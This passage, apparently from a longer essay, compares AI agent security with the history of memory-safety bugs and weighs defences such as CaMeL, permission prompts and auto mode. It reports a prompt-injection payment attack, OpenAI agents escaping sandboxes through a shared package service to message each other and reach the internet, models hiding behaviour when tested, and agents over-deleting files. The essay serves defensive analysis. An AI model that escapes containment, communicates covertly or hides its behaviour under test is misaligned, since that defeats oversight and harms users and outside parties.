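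Sometimes no rule about the source of data can separate an attack from a legitimate request. In the two attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' system, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking every payment based on the file would have stopped the attack, but it would also have stopped the legitimate payment. CaMeL's evaluation included the same case.

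### Software that pursues goals

Unlike a memory error, which does nothing until some input triggers it, an agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains how OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes before breaking into Hugging Face. The sandboxes blocked direct internet connections but let the agents download software packages through a shared service. The agents used that service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

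*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the escape at OpenAI as a failure of implementation, because the container broke established security principles. The package service could make requests on the agents' behalf that nobody checked, and agents that were supposed to be isolated could all write to it. This is the paper's answer to some people's conclusion that no container will hold a sufficiently capable agent.

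This is true, but people could say the same after almost any escape. A careful programmer could also have prevented Heartbleed, but that was a poor reason to keep relying on careful programmers. The stronger part of the reply is that companies can tighten explicit rules reliably. If a company removes an agent's access to a service and the enforcement works, every model the company uses afterwards also lacks that access. Training a model not to use the service gives no such assurance.

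An agent's goals may also make tests less informative. Williams-King and colleagues point out that malicious programs often behave harmlessly when they detect that someone is examining them. Ransomware from Russian groups, for instance, often does nothing on a computer with a Russian keyboard. A capable model might likewise recognise a test and hide its behaviour. Memory errors can't do this, and software companies learned about them largely by testing.

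Engineers have experience with software that may be hostile, since phones run apps from thousands of unknown developers. But a phone app usually does one job and needs few permissions. *AI Injection Attacks* gives the example of a user who wants an agent to book a restaurant, order flowers and email a calendar reminder. The agent would need access to the user's accounts and personal data, and would be much less useful in a sandbox without them.

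### New models and young deployments

C changed slowly, so engineers could expect a protection designed for it to be useful for years, even if attackers eventually found ways round it. AI models change within months, so a company that sees GPT-5.5 resist attacks that often worked on GPT-4.1 may reasonably prefer to wait for a better model rather than accept CaMeL's drawbacks today.

Rapid change also favours protections outside the model. CaMeL reduced performance less for the strongest models, so the loss may shrink as models improve, without further work on the design. Because Odersky and colleagues treat the model as a possible attacker, a company using their approach could replace the model without having to show that the new one is trustworthy.

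Agents would also be much easier to change than old C code. Billions of lines of C and C++ are in use, while the Scala system is about as long as a single large source file. A company could change its agents' default permissions in one update, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default.

Developers' habits may be harder to change, because they build their working methods around agents that can run any command. If a safer design removes that ability, they will have to reorganise their work, which will take more effort the longer they wait.

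*Talent Isn't a Security Strategy* describes a cycle in which companies rush to release features and risks accumulate until an incident forces a change. It places AI agents in the stage before the incident. The intrusion into Hugging Face might end that stage, but OpenAI's customers will probably press for change less than they would if they had suffered a large loss themselves.

### Who pays for failure and prevention

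| | Memory errors | Agent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the people who use the software | The agent's user, or outsiders such as Hugging Face |
| Who pays for prevention | Software makers, through retraining, new code and computing | Users, through time and unfinished tasks; AI companies, through building and running checks |
| Whether the safer option is faster | Rust was for Android's developers; bounds checks slow programs slightly | Permission prompts and CaMeL are not; auto mode interrupts less than prompts but more than bypass mode |

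A developer who uses a coding agent does the work of preventing mistakes and bears much of the harm from them, which should encourage a sensible balance. But each prompt interrupts the developer immediately, while a serious mistake is rare and may never happen. The developer has even less reason to take precautions when the harm falls on outsiders.

Competition discourages AI companies from being cautious. *AI Injection Attacks* compares them to the United States in the late 1950s, which built a thousand nuclear missiles because it wrongly believed the Soviet Union already had that many. Each AI company fears that a competitor will win the market with a more powerful and less restricted agent. A company may therefore hesitate to adopt a design that completes fewer tasks, even if its engineers consider it safer.

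Android's engineers also kept using Rust because they had to undo fewer of their changes. For agents, the protection that people have a selfish reason to adopt is not the strongest one. Among the protections that coding agents already use, auto mode comes closest to offering a benefit like Rust's, and people accept it because it saves them time. But it relies on a classifier, so it guarantees nothing. CaMeL offers a guarantee but makes the agent less useful.

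The Scala experiments suggest this could change. Odersky and colleagues think their agents did better at customer service because the language returned clearly structured results and the compiler explained mistakes. Sumner found compiler errors similarly useful when agents rewrote Bun. If agents also worked better this way on everyday programming, developers might choose the safer design for its convenience. So far, the evidence on coding comes from one model, which did slightly worse with this design.

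### Managing agents like employees

Software may also be the wrong thing to compare agents with. Christodorescu and colleagues ask when people should treat a language model as a computer program and when as a fallible human. A company can't prove that its accountant will never steal or misunderstand a request. It limits how much the accountant can spend alone, requires a second signature for large payments and has somebody check the books, but it doesn't make a manager approve every email.

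This view fits overreach better than the comparison with memory errors does. A good employee who is told to clean up old branches but isn't sure which copies the manager means will ask. Experienced users of Claude Code already seem to supervise it somewhat like an employee.

But agents lack much of what makes employees trustworthy. An employee who steals can lose their job or go to prison, but these threats may not deter an agent. A con artist who fools one employee may not fool the next, because people have different weaknesses, whereas the same text may fool thousands of copies of a model. A manager can also learn less from an agent's long record of good work if the company replaces the model every few months. And an agent can delete a thousand files before its supervisor has time to notice.

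Companies use safeguards even with people they trust. A bank, for example, may require two employees to open the vault. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends a similar safeguard for agents, in which models interpret the request and plan the work while separate software enforces fixed limits. In the old-branches case, the server could refuse to delete any branch the team had marked as protected, whatever the agent concluded. The agent would still have to ask the user which of the others to delete.
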